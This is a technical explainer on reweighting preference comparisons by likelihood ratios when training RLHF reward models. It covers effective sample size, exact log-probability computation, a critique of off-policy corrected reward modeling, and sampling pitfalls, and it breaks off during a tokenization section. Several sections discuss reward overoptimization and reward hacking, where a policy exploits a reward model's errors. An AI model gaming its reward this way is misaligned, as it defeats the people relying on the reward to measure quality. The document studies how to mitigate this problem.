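# Exact and estimated likelihood ratios for reweighting preference data in reward model training

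## Why preference comparisons are reweighted

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on tasks where people can recognize a good answer more easily than they can write a rule for one. People mark which of two responses to the same prompt they prefer. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to these judgments so that it gives any response a numerical score, and then train the language model to write responses that score well. The responses people compare usually come from an earlier version of the language model, and sometimes from another company's model or from human writers. The reward model is then used to score text from a language model that writes differently from those sources.

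Reweighting is a statistical correction for this mismatch. The generating model, with distribution μ, is the language model or other source that wrote the responses in the data. The current model, with distribution π, is the language model now in training, whose responses the reward model must score. The developer weights each old comparison by the probability of its two responses under the current model divided by their probability under the generating model, then refits the reward model on the weighted data. This requires no new labels. The difficulty is finding the weights, which the developer can sometimes compute exactly and must otherwise estimate.

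### From a comparison to a reward

A record of preference data holds a prompt, two responses and a label. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) published 64,832 such records, each containing a Reddit post, two short summaries of it and a paid labeler's choice between them.

The usual bridge from choices to scores is a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed in 1952. It supposes that every response y to a prompt x has a reward r(x, y), a real number, and that the chance of a person preferring one response depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

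P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred, and a response whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% chance of being preferred. Adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities, so the zero point is arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues set it at the average score of the summaries that Reddit users wrote for their own posts.

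The reward model is itself a language model with an extra layer that outputs one number. Training searches for parameters that make the recorded labels likely. If y₊ is the response the labeler chose and y₋ the other, the loss on one comparison is

−log σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋))

A reward model incurs a loss of 0.13 when it scores the chosen response 2 points higher than the rejected one, 0.69 when it scores the two equally, and 2.13 when it scores the chosen response 2 points lower. Training minimizes the average loss over the dataset, which depends on which pairs the dataset contains and how often each kind appears.

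### How the current model leaves the data behind

In the reinforcement learning stage, the language model π writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an optimizer raises the probability of responses that scored well. Each step moves π away from the starting model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this distance as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the log of the ratio between the new model's probability and the starting model's, averaged over the new model's own responses. The divergence rose throughout training, and it grew roughly quadratically with the number of steps in runs that did not penalize it.

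Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI warned in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) that if the trained model ends up far from the one that wrote the compared texts, the reward model "will suffer a large distributional shift". To limit this, they kept sampling from the model as it changed, sent the samples to labelers, and retrained the reward model 19 times during a run, pausing the run whenever labels fell behind schedule. On summaries of Reddit posts, labelers preferred the result 71% of the time to that of a model trained only on comparisons from the starting model. On two simpler tasks, continuing a text in a positive or a descriptive style, the fresh labels made almost no difference. The harm from shift therefore depends on the task, and collecting fresh labels to reduce it is expensive.

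A reward model can become less accurate as a language model is trained against it. Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgment. They had it label pairs, fitted smaller reward models to the labels, and trained language models against those smaller models. The larger model's score of the resulting text rose and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising. Stiennon and colleagues found the same problem with human labelers, whose preferences became negatively correlated with the reward model's scores under strong optimization. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) also describes this loss of accuracy and addresses it by adapting the reward model to the latest responses during training.

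Some of this decline has other causes. A reward model fitted to limited data makes random errors, and optimizing for high scores favors text that the model overrates, even if the kind of text doesn't change. Gao and colleagues treat this selection effect as a separate mechanism, though they note that in its simplest form it could only slow the true reward's rise, not make it fall. Also, not every reward fails as the model changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) tracked a judge that estimates the probability that an answer is correct, over 100 training steps and 25,600 sampled answers. Its average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy throughout. But that judge was predicting agreement with an answer key, which is a narrower task than predicting what people like.

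Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, identify the part of the problem that reweighting can address. Let θ° be the reward model parameters with the lowest average loss on pairs from the model that generated the old responses, and θ* those with the lowest average loss on pairs from the current model. More labels on the old responses bring ordinary training closer to θ°, but scoring the current model's responses calls for θ*. The two are the same at the first step of reinforcement learning and generally differ afterwards, unless the reward model is flexible enough to reproduce the true preferences everywhere. Their method, off-policy corrected reward modeling, periodically refits the reward model on reweighted old comparisons.

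Collecting more comparisons from the old source is therefore a weak substitute, and separate evidence suggests that its returns diminish quickly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the best true reward that each could deliver. The gain followed the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which rises only from about 2.5 to 3.6 over that 500-fold range. For their smallest reward models, the plain logarithm, which also grows slowly, fitted about as well. They optimized by picking or upweighting samples from a fixed model, without reinforcement learning, so a model that drifts further might do worse than their curve predicts.

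### The importance-weighting identity

*Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) studies statistical models that are fitted to inputs from one population and used on another. Under covariate shift, the frequencies of inputs differ between the populations, but the relation between an input and its outcome stays the same. If the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters gives the true probabilities, then in large samples the best weight for each observation is the ratio of the two populations' densities at that input. In preference data, the input is a prompt with two responses, and the outcome is the label.

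The derivation takes one line. Let z run over a finite list of possible pairs, and let L(z) be the reward model's loss on pair z, averaged over the labels people might give it. Then

Σ π(z) L(z) = Σ μ(z) · [π(z) / μ(z)] · L(z)

The left side is the average loss over the current model's pairs, which the developer wants but has no labels for. The right side is an average over the generating model's pairs, which do have labels, with each loss multiplied by the importance weight w(z) = π(z) / μ(z). The right side follows from the left by multiplying and dividing by μ(z). *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) gives the same derivation with integrals for continuous inputs.

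A made-up case with three possible pairs shows it at work.

| Pair | Probability under μ | Probability under π | Weight w | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.6 | 6 | 1.0 |

The reward model looks good on the data from μ, with an unweighted average loss of 0.37, because it does well on the common pair A. On the current model's pairs, the average loss is 0.77. Weighting the data from μ gives the same average, 0.02 + 0.15 + 0.60 = 0.77.

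For language models that draw the two responses independently, the weight works out as

w = [π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x)] / [μ(y₁ | x) · μ(y₂ | x)]

The full probability of a record also includes the probabilities of the prompt and the label, but Ackermann and colleagues show that these cancel because they appear in both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio. Training then minimizes the average of each comparison's loss multiplied by its weight, so a comparison with weight 6 has the same effect on the parameters as six unweighted copies.

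### What the identity requires

Canceling the label probability assumes that people shown the same pair are as likely to choose the first response now as they were when the data was collected. That is reasonable if labelers see only the text and the same pool of labelers works from the same instructions. This assumption fails when the instructions change. The labelers whom Ziegler and colleagues hired favored summaries that copied whole sentences, and they matched the researchers' own choices on only 46% of four-way Reddit comparisons, where guessing would give 25%. Stiennon and colleagues gave their labelers detailed guidance and regular feedback, and reached 77% agreement on two-way choices. The two percentages are not directly comparable, but no ratio of response probabilities could turn the first kind of labels into the second. The prompts must also come from the same distribution, or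 the weight needs a further factor for them. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) splits its measure of shift into a part due to prompts and a part due to the model.

The identity also divides by μ(z), so every pair that the current model can produce must have been possible under the source. Ackermann and colleagues point out that language models meet this condition automatically, because their softmax output gives every token a nonzero probability. But a response with a one-in-a-trillion chance under μ will not appear in a dataset of ordinary size, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey of the field, warns that optimization can move a model onto outputs that were rare or absent in the preference data. Reweighting changes how much each existing comparison counts, but it cannot supply missing ones. Aouad and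 colleagues analyze the extreme case where the rewards of different responses are independent. A response that appears in no comparison then has only the average expected reward, so an optimizer gains nothing by choosing it. Real reward models generalize between similar responses, which makes missing comparisons less of a problem. Reweighting is still limited by overlap, the degree to which the current model's responses were also likely under the source.

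Finally, the developer must know the ratio or estimate it well. We can measure mistakes as a log-ratio error, the natural log of the estimated weight ŵ minus the natural log of the true weight. The unit is the nat, and an error of 1 nat makes the estimated weight about 2.7 times the true one. Kimura and Hino note that ratio estimates become much less accurate when the two distributions are far apart, but that is when a reward model most needs the correction.

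### Effective sample size

Even perfect weights have a cost. The identity is exact for averages over all possible data, but in a small sample a few heavily weighted comparisons can settle the outcome, and Kimura and Hino describe plain importance weighting as unbiased but numerically unstable for that reason. The effective sample size puts a number on it:

effective sample size = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

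If five comparisons have weights 1.4, 1.2, 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6, the weights sum to 5 and their squares to 5.4, so the effective sample size is 25 / 5.4, or about 4.6, only slightly below five. If the weights are instead 4, 0.5, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.1, they still sum to 5, but their squares sum to 16.3, and the effective sample size falls to about 1.5. The reward model then learns nearly everything from a single label, which the labeler may have gotten wrong.

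When responses are long, the second case is the more likely of the two, because every token contributes a factor to the ratio. Suppose each response in a pair has 50 tokens, and the current model gives each token a log-probability 0.05 nats higher than the generating model did. The differences add up to 5 nats over the pair's 100 tokens, so the weight is e^5, or about 148.

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* uses the chi-square divergence, a standard measure of distance between distributions, for the shift between a reward model's training data and the model it must score. The average squared weight under μ equals 1 plus this divergence, so in a large sample the effective sample size is about the number of comparisons divided by 1 plus the divergence. At a divergence of 9, for example, ten thousand comparisons have an effective sample size of about one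 thousand.

The measure depends only on how unequal the weights are, so five comparisons that all have a weight of 0.001 get a perfect score of 5, even though the current model would almost never produce any of them. The average weight shows the problem, because it is 0.001 here and should be close to 1 when the data cover what the current model writes.

### Three ways to get the ratio

A developer who has the generating model, or its saved log-probabilities, can compute the exact ratio by summing each model's token log-probabilities over the two responses, subtracting the generating model's total from the current model's, and exponentiating the difference. If the source is unknown, the developer can get a proxy ratio by fitting a language model to the responses, or choosing an existing one that resembles the source, and using its probabilities in the denominator. The developer can also get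 a classifier ratio by training a classifier to distinguish the current model's responses from those in the data and computing the weight from its odds. The distinction between the last two methods goes back to older work on covariate shift. In *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues (2007) contrasted the naive approach of estimating each density first with estimating the ratio directly.

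The choice between an exact and an estimated ratio depends mostly on the data. A laboratory can compute the exact ratio if it collected the comparisons from its own model and still has that model. Ackermann and colleagues list this need for the generating model's probabilities as a limitation of their method. For a public dataset from an unnamed or closed model, the ratio has to be estimated with the proxy or the classifier. Human-written text has no log-probabilities to look up, so the classifier, which needs only samples from the two distributions, is often the more natural tool for it and for mixtures of many sources. Many datasets combine these cases. Stiennon and colleagues drew their summaries from the current model, the initial model, several baselines and Reddit users, so a single comparison could pair a summary that has a computable probability with one that has none.

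## Computing the exact ratio from log-probabilities

Computing the exact ratio takes only simple arithmetic and little time. But exact weights for long responses vary enormously, and the main published method that computes them for reward models shrinks them almost to 1 before training.

### The weight of a pair

The derivation starts from the probability of a whole record. Suppose someone draws a prompt x, the current model writes two responses to it independently, and a labeler prefers the first. The probability of that record is

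P(x) · π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x) · P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x)

For the generating model, the same expression holds with μ in place of π. If neither the prompts nor the labelers' judgments have changed, dividing one by the other cancels the first and last factors. Four terms remain:

w = [π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x)] / [μ(y₁ | x) · μ(y₂ | x)]

The weight is the same whichever response won. It depends on both responses because the reward model's loss is a function of the difference between their scores. If the current model has become ten times more likely to write one response and ten times less likely to write the other, the pair keeps a weight of 1.

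Leaving out the denominator makes the weights depend heavily on response length. Weighted preference optimization, which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, weights each pair by π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x) alone. Ackermann and colleagues show that this corrects for the shift only if the generating model gave every response the same probability. No real language model does, because each extra token lowers a response's probability. If a typical token lowers the log-probability by 1.5 nats, a pair of 40-token responses gets e^30 times the weight of a pair of 50-token responses, whatever the current model has learned. Dividing by μ removes most of this effect, since μ falls with length in much the same way. (The public code for weighted preference optimization normalizes for length instead.) *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with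 Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) also applies importance sampling to methods that skip the reward model.

### The calculation, step by step

A language model assigns each token a probability given the prompt and the tokens before it. The probability of a response is the product of these probabilities, so its log-probability is the sum of the token log-probabilities.

1. Feed the prompt and the first response to the generating model and read off the log-probability of each response token. The model doesn't have to write anything, so one pass scores the whole response.
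2. Add these up to get the sequence log-probability. The prompt's own tokens don't count.
3. Repeat for the second response, and then for both responses under the current model.
4. For each response, subtract the generating model's total from the current model's.
5. Add the two differences. The result is log w.
6. Exponentiate it to get w.

Here is an invented example:

| | Log-probability under μ | Log-probability under π | Difference |
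|---|---|---|---|
| First response | −80.0 | −77.5 | +2.5 |
| Second response | −75.0 | −78.0 | −3.0 |
| Pair | −155.0 | −155.5 | −0.5 |

The weight is e^−0.5, or about 0.61. The current model is about 12 times more likely than the generating model to write the first response but about 20 times less likely to write the second. It is therefore less likely to produce the pair, and the pair's loss should count for about 61% of its unweighted value.

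In practice, the calculation has to stay in logarithms until the last step. The pair's probability under μ is e^−155, or about 5 × 10⁻⁶⁸, which is too small for the 32-bit numbers often used for such work. Without logarithms, the computer would round the numerator and denominator to zero and the division would fail.

The generating model's totals never change, so the developer can compute them once and store them. Only the current model's totals need recomputing before each refit of the reward model.

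### How length widens the spread

Under the generating model, the average weight is exactly 1 for responses of any length, but the spread around that average grows with length. Each weight is a product of one ratio per token, so the average squared weight also grows roughly as a product.

Suppose that each token multiplies the average squared weight by 1.02, regardless of the tokens before it. This corresponds to a small change in behavior. The per-token log-ratios have a standard deviation of about 0.14 nats, so the current model typically makes a token around 15% more or less likely than before. Over the 200 tokens in a pair of 100-token responses, the average squared weight reaches 1.02²⁰⁰, or about 52, so the effective sample size is only about 2% of the dataset.

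| Tokens in the pair | Average squared weight | Effective size of 100,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.7 | 37,000 |
| 100 | 7.2 | 14,000 |
| 200 | 52 | 1,900 |
| 400 | 2,750 | 36 |

If the language model has changed by the same amount per token, doubling the length of a response squares the factor by which reweighting reduces the effective sample size. A dataset that is large enough for one-sentence summaries can therefore be nearly useless for answers of a few paragraphs.

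A second calculation avoids the assumption about tokens. The average squared weight under μ equals the average weight under π, because multiplying by one factor of π/μ turns an average over the old data into an average over the new. An average is never smaller than the exponential of the average logarithm. The average of log w under π is the KL divergence for the pair, which is twice the divergence D for a single response. So the effective sample size can't be more than the number of comparisons times e^(−2D). If the current model has moved 3 nats from the generating model, 100,000 comparisons have an effective size of at most about 250. At 6 nats the bound is below one, so in a real dataset a handful of comparisons determine the fit. Reinforcement learning often moves the model much further, and Ackermann and colleagues plot runs on a scale of tens of nats.

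### Off-policy corrected reward modeling

Ackermann and colleagues' method, off-policy corrected reward modeling, is the most direct test of exact ratios on reward models so far. Their main experiments use TL;DR, a Reddit summarization task. They trained a language model to imitate human-written summaries and used it to generate 278,496 pairs of responses. Like Gao and colleagues, they replaced human labelers with a larger "gold" reward model, which had 8 billion parameters, and always labeled the higher-scoring summary as preferred. They also used the gold model to evaluate the finished language models, so the experiments measure how well the outputs match the gold model's preferences and only indirectly how well they match people's.

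Training runs in stages. In the first stage, the current model and the generating model are identical, so every weight is 1 and the developer fits the reward model as usual. The developer then trains the language model on 100,000 samples with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Next, the developer scores all the old pairs under the updated language model, computes their weights and refits the reward model.

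PPO normally penalizes KL divergence from the starting model, which keeps the language model in the region where the reward model is reliable. At the start of the second stage, Ackermann and colleagues instead measure this penalty from the current model, reasoning that the refitted reward model is now reliable there. They also reset the optimizer and PPO's value network, which predicts how much reward to expect.

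In principle the reward model should be refitted after every update of the language model, since every update changes π. That would take too much compute, and shorter stages also gave worse results, possibly because the value network needs roughly 20,000 samples to become accurate after each reset.

The exact ratio takes little compute to obtain when the models are available. Computing the weights took about 10 minutes on eight A100 processors, and refitting the reward model took another 42. A full run of three stages took 653 minutes, most of it spent generating text, compared with 549 minutes for ordinary PPO.

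The win rates below are for Pythia 1B, a small open language model with a billion parameters. A win means the gold model scored Pythia's summary above the human-written summary of the same post.

| Method | Win rate over three seeds |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.8% ± 4.5 |
| Direct preference optimization (no reward model) | 43.7% ± 0.7 |
| Weighted preference optimization | 47.0% ± 2.2 |
| PPO | 62.9% ± 2.7 |
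| Off-policy corrected, two stages | 71.4% ± 2.9 |
| Off-policy corrected, three stages | 73.6% ± 1.7 |

Larger models also improved, though each was run only once. Three stages raised the win rate from 80.5% to 89.6% for Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, and from 64.9% to 79.8% for Pythia with 6.9 billion. Gains on a chatbot task were smaller, from 21.3% to 24.5% for Pythia 1B and from 66.1% to 69.5% for Qwen. When GPT-4.1 nano, a commercial language model, supplied both the labels and the verdicts, the Pythia 1B win rate on summaries rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. The full procedure therefore works better than plain PPO across several models and two judges, but these results don't show whether the importance weights are responsible.

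### The exponent of 0.001

Ackermann and colleagues used the raw weights only in a small demonstration, where each "response" was a point in a plane and the reward model had four hidden units. Ordinary PPO stopped improving early, while three rounds of reweighting came close to the best possible reward. The weights can vary far less with two coordinates than with dozens of tokens.

In the language experiments they transformed each weight before using it:

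v = [w / (α + (1 − α) · w)]^η, with α = 0.9 and η = 0.001

The fraction inside the brackets divides π by a mixture of 90% μ and 10% π, so it cannot exceed 10. The exponent, which comes from Shimodaira's work on covariate shift, pulls every weight toward 1. It leaves the weights unchanged at η = 1 and makes them all equal at η = 0. Ackermann and colleagues say that flattening the weights brings back some bias but helps when data is limited. Their error bound also grows in proportion to the largest weight, which is another reason to keep the weights small.

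But an exponent of 0.001 is extreme. Without the cap, it reduces the weight of a pair with a log ratio of 100 nats from about 10⁴³ to e^0.1, or about 1.1. With the cap, no weight can exceed 10^0.001, or about 1.002. The weight of the pair in the worked example changes from 0.61 to 0.9995.

A log ratio of +100 will practically never appear in the data. The weights average 1 under μ, so at most a fraction e^−100 of comparisons can have a weight of e^100 or more. Once the language model has changed, the average log ratio on the old comparisons is negative, and the informative part of the range is below zero. A log ratio of −100 nats gives a flattened weight of about 0.90, so unless some log ratios are even lower, the reward model trains with weights between 0.90 and 1.002. The effective sample size is then almost the whole dataset, but the loss is also almost the unweighted loss, so its minimum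 is close to θ°, which the method was meant to move away from.

The paper justifies the exponent with a rule of thumb. Responses in the chatbot experiments have up to 106 tokens, and the paper claims that an exponent of 0.001 with α = 1 gives approximately the geometric mean of the per-token ratios. That exponent is too small. The geometric mean of n ratios is their product raised to the power 1/n, so the exponent would be 1/106, or 0.009, for one response of 106 tokens and 1/212, or 0.005, for a pair. An exponent of 0.001 would be right for a pair with 1,000 tokens in total. For a log ratio of −100 nats over 212 tokens, the geometric mean is 0.62, but an exponent of 0.001 gives 0.90.

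The geometric mean may still be a sensible choice, since it stops the spread from growing with length. But it is not an importance weight, so averages weighted by it don't equal averages over the current model's responses.

A test of other exponents on the summarization task gave these results for two stages:

| η | α | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.9 | 74.4% |
| 0.001 | 1.0 | 74.3% |
| 0.003 | 1.0 | 70.0% |
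| 0.01 | 1.0 | 74.3% |
| 0.03 | 1.0 | 72.2% |
| PPO | – | 64.4% |

When the exponent η is 0.03, a log ratio of −100 nats reduces a comparison's influence to 5% of normal. That setting can therefore reweight the data substantially, yet it did no better than η = 0.001, which barely reweights it. The win rate falls, rises and falls again as η increases, which looks more like variation between runs than an effect of the weights. The table also lacks the most useful row, η = 0, which would weight all comparisons equally and keep the rest of the method the same.

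### Where the gain comes from

An ablation on Pythia 1B, with a single seed, separates some of the other ingredients:

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with value network and optimizer reset | 60.0% |
| PPO with the new KL reference only | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

Moving the KL reference while keeping the original reward model accounts for 7.9 of the 9.0 points between PPO and the two-stage method. The remaining 1.1 points are less than the standard deviation of the two-stage win rate across seeds in the main experiment, which was 2.9. Some of that variation comes from different starting models, so runs that share a starting model may differ by less, but one run per row is still too few to establish a difference of this size. The third stage adds 3.1 points, but it also moves the reference again.

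Refitting could help even without the weights. A second fit to the same data will probably make somewhat different random errors, so text that the first fit overrated will score lower. An η = 0 run would also measure this effect.

In a follow-up, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) return to the summarization task with the same gold model. They study the moved KL reference on its own, under the name "reference resets", without refitting the reward model. With GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that needs no value network, resets raised the win rate of Pythia 1B from 62.2% to 78.1%. Weakening the KL penalty did not match this. They explain that long training between resets settles the language model in a region where small changes to its parameters barely alter the reward, and they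 measured lower reward model loss there. A reward model can thus become more accurate on the current model's responses without itself changing.

This is strong evidence that the resets produced much of the earlier method's improvement too. The 78.1% even exceeds the 73.6% from three stages of reweighting, though the two papers used different algorithms and tuning. The exception is Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, which resets alone left at 82.0%, against 82.5% without them, whereas the full off-policy corrected method had improved it by 9 points over PPO. In that case, the slight reweighting or the refit itself may have helped in addition to the KL reference, but the 9 points come from a single run.

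The other follow-up used off-policy correction as a point of comparison. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, propose a method that leaves the reward model alone and reduces the influence of responses on which a small change in the reward model's final layer would reverse the verdict, from better than average to worse or the other way round. On TL;DR with Pythia 1B, they report the following win rates:

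| Method | Win rate at the end of training |
|---|---|
| Dr.GRPO, a variant of GRPO | 21.0% ± 5.4 |
| Dr.GRPO with off-policy correction | 57.6% (one seed) |
| Their method | 60.0% ± 2.0 |
| Their method with off-policy correction | 62.3% (one seed) |

Most of the improvement from 21.0% to 57.6% is due to the baseline's collapse by the end of the run. Plain Dr.GRPO reached 55.8% at its best point during training, so a developer who could recognize that point and stop there would have obtained nearly the same result without any correction. Preventing the collapse is still useful, because that point is hard to recognize when the only available score comes from the faulty reward model. Ono and colleagues also describe the correction inconsistently, as importance weighting in one place and as retraining on the current model's own completions in another. Retraining this way would be a different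 and more powerful remedy if those completions came with new labels.

None of these experiments uses language data to compare a reward model trained with substantial exact weights to an otherwise identical unweighted one. The identity behind the weights is correct, and the toy experiment shows that it works when the weights stay moderate. For responses of ordinary length, the published gains are evidence for a procedure in which the exact ratio plays a very small part.

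### The need for the generating model

Ackermann and colleagues name the need for the generating model's probabilities as a limitation, and this need applies to every sample in the reward model's training data. They suggest preference data from other language models for future work. If a laboratory adds comparisons from a source that it can't score, it can't complete step 1 of the calculation for those rows and must either leave them out or estimate their denominators.

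## When a computed log-probability is not the sampling probability

Sampling software usually alters a model's token probabilities before drawing a token. The denominator of the importance weight, μ(y | x), is the probability with which the whole system, including its settings, produced the response. The numerator, π(y | x), is the probability with which the current model will produce it while the reward model is in use. A developer who loads both models and sums each model's raw token log-probabilities may therefore get the wrong value for both.

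The error in the log-ratio is the error in log π minus the error in log μ. If the same mistake affects both log-probabilities, the errors cancel only to the extent that the two models give similar probabilities, and those probabilities become less similar as training proceeds.

### Temperature

Most sampling software has a temperature setting, T, which makes the choice of tokens more or less random. If p(v) is the model's original probability for token v, the probability at temperature T is

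p_T(v) = p(v)^(1/T) / Σᵤ p(u)^(1/T)

A temperature below 1 shifts probability toward the more likely tokens. If only two tokens are possible, with probabilities 0.70 and 0.30, a temperature of 0.7 changes these to 0.77 and 0.23.

A developer who samples at temperature 0.7 but scores at 1.0 underestimates the log-probability of the likelier token by 0.10 nats and overestimates that of the rarer one by 0.27. Averaged over the tokens the sampler picks, the computed log-probability is 0.012 nats too low per token. If 300 tokens in a row had these probabilities, the log of the denominator would typically be 3.7 nats too low, making the weight about 40 times too large.

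The developer can correct this by applying the formula at every position before adding up the logs. This requires the model, because the sum in the formula runs over the whole vocabulary and changes from one position to the next. Without the other tokens' probabilities, the developer can't convert a stored log-probability from one temperature to another.

The numerator and denominator can also need different temperatures. Ackermann and colleagues generated their preference data at 1.0 and their reinforcement learning rollouts, the responses that the reward model scores during training, at 0.7. Weights that match this design would have π in the numerator at 0.7 and μ in the denominator at 1.0. They define the weights without mentioning temperature and don't report which temperature they used to calculate them. Scoring both models at the same temperature would make the numerator wrong at 1.0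 or the denominator wrong at 0.7.

With unmodified weights, a temperature mismatch would matter even at the first step, when the two models are identical and every weight would otherwise be 1. If one model samples at temperature 1.0 and the other at 0.7, each token in the two-token example contributes a factor of either 1.10 or 0.77. The average squared weight is 1.0236 per token, or about 10 for a pair with 100 tokens in total, which reduces the effective sample size to about a tenth of the dataset. The mismatch has almost no effect in the published experiments, because the exponent of 0.001 divides every log-ratio error by 1,000. An error of 5 nats therefore changes the training weight by no more than about 0.5%.

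### Top-p and top-k truncation

Samplers often exclude unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold p. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) also describes min-p sampling, which keeps tokens whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's, and ε-sampling, which keeps tokens above a fixed probability. After any of these cuts, the sampler divides the remaining probabilities by their total so that they add up to 1, a step that *Fast Collaborative Inference via Distributed Speculative Decoding* (2025) calls renormalization.

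If five tokens have probabilities 0.50, 0.25, 0.15, 0.07 and 0.03, top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.85 keeps the first three, which total 0.90, and rescales them to 0.56, 0.28 and 0.17. Scoring with the full distribution then underestimates the log-probability of each kept token by 0.105 nats. The kept total can't exceed 1, so the error always has the same sign and accumulates with length. At a threshold of 0.95 it is at most 0.051 nats per token, or 15 nats over 300 tokens. It is usually lower, because the error is tiny wherever one token has nearly all the probability.

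To repair this, the developer rebuilds the kept set at each position and renormalizes. The order matters when a sampler uses two rules. According to *FlashSampling* (2026), the inference programs vLLM and FlashInfer apply top-k first and then top-p to what is left. With k = 3 and p = 0.8, top-k first raises the probabilities of the three most likely tokens above to 0.56, 0.28 and 0.17. Top-p then reduces the third token's probability to zero, because the first two already total 0.83. If top-p came first, the sampler would keep the third token, because the first two total only 0.75 in the full distribution.

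Truncation also invalidates Ackermann and colleagues' argument that a softmax output makes every response possible under the generating model, because a truncated sampler gives zero probability to the tokens it cuts. Suppose that the current model samples from its full distribution and, at each position, has a 2% chance of choosing a token outside the set that the generating model would have kept. Only 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13%, of its 100-token pairs could then have appeared in the data. The developer cannot estimate the reward model's loss on the other 87% from old data, however much there is. The developer can detect this gap from the weights, which average 0.13 instead of 1.

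The opposite case, where the data came from the full distribution and only the current model truncates, is less harmful. Some old comparisons correctly get a weight of zero, so the developer loses data, perhaps most of it, but the weighted average remains correct.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a technical report on an open language model, describes a fix for reinforcement learning. The training software saves a mask, the set of tokens that the sampler kept at each position, and applies it to the updated model when computing the ratio. The report says that this keeps the model's language consistent during training with top-p sampling. The fix is less suitable for a reward model. In reinforcement learning, the two models are usually a few updates apart and would keep nearly the same tokens. A reward model may have to score responses from a model that has trained on 100,000 more samples. That model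 will keep its own sets of tokens, so a numerator computed with the old masks is not the probability that it would sample the response. A developer who expects to reweight should generate the comparison data without truncation, even if labelers then read some worse responses.

### Prompts and chat templates

Both probabilities depend on the exact prompt, including any formatting and hidden instructions. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch et al., 2024) reproduces the early Reddit summarization work and lists more than 20 details that affect the result. Ackermann and colleagues built their experiments on its code, which inserts each post into a template that ends with "TL;DR:". If the prompt exceeds 512 tokens, the code deletes the last paragraph instead of cutting at the limit, which shortens one example prompt from 519 tokens to 449. A scoring script that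 keeps the first 512 tokens would compute the summary's probability given a different prompt.

The placement of a single space can change a computed log-probability. Huang and colleagues leave no space after "TL;DR:" and put one at the start of the summary. Many tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, attach a space to the word that follows it, so moving the space into the prompt changes the last token of the prompt and the first token of the response.

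A chat model's input includes a system prompt, which users often don't see, and markers that separate the speakers. An instruction to answer in one sentence makes short answers far more likely, so leaving it out when scoring can badly underestimate their probability. The denominator should be computed with the original system prompt and template, and the numerator with the ones the current model will use. If these differ, the weight is still valid provided the labelers' judgments depend only on the visible question and the two answers. A commercial provider may change its hidden instructions or serve an altered model, and then the developer can't reproduce the denominator exactly.

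### Where a response ends

The probability of a response includes the probability of stopping at its end. A language model stops by producing an end-of-text token, and a sum of token log-probabilities that omits this token gives the log-probability that a response begins with the text. If the generating model would stop there with probability 0.6 and the current model with probability 0.2, omitting the token makes the weight three times too large.

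Code can accidentally drop the end-of-text token. Programs pad the shorter responses in a batch and exclude the padding tokens from later calculations. Huang and colleagues advise against the common practice of padding with the end-of-text token, because training then ignores the real endings and the model often fails to stop. The same practice would leave the real endings out of the sequence log-probability.

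A length limit also affects which terms belong in a response's log-probability. The sampler in Huang and colleagues' code always draws 53 tokens, then discards everything after the first end-of-text token. The discarded tokens don't belong in the sum, because the probabilities of all possible continuations add up to 1. A response that reaches the limit without ending has no end-of-text token, so its log-probability is the sum of its 53 token log-probabilities. If the current model may write longer responses, it can produce exactly that text only by sampling the end-of-text token next. The end-of-text probability then belongs in the numerator of the likelihood ratio but not the denominator.

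### One text, several token sequences

Many datasets store responses as text, which the developer must turn back into tokens before scoring. Different token sequences can spell the same text. A model might write "unhappy" as one token or as "un" followed by "happy", but a tokenizer always returns the same split. If the generating model sampled a different split, the developer scores a sequence that the model never produced.

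The full probability of a text is the sum over every token sequence that spells it:

μ(text | x) = Σ μ(t | x), over all token sequences t that spell the text

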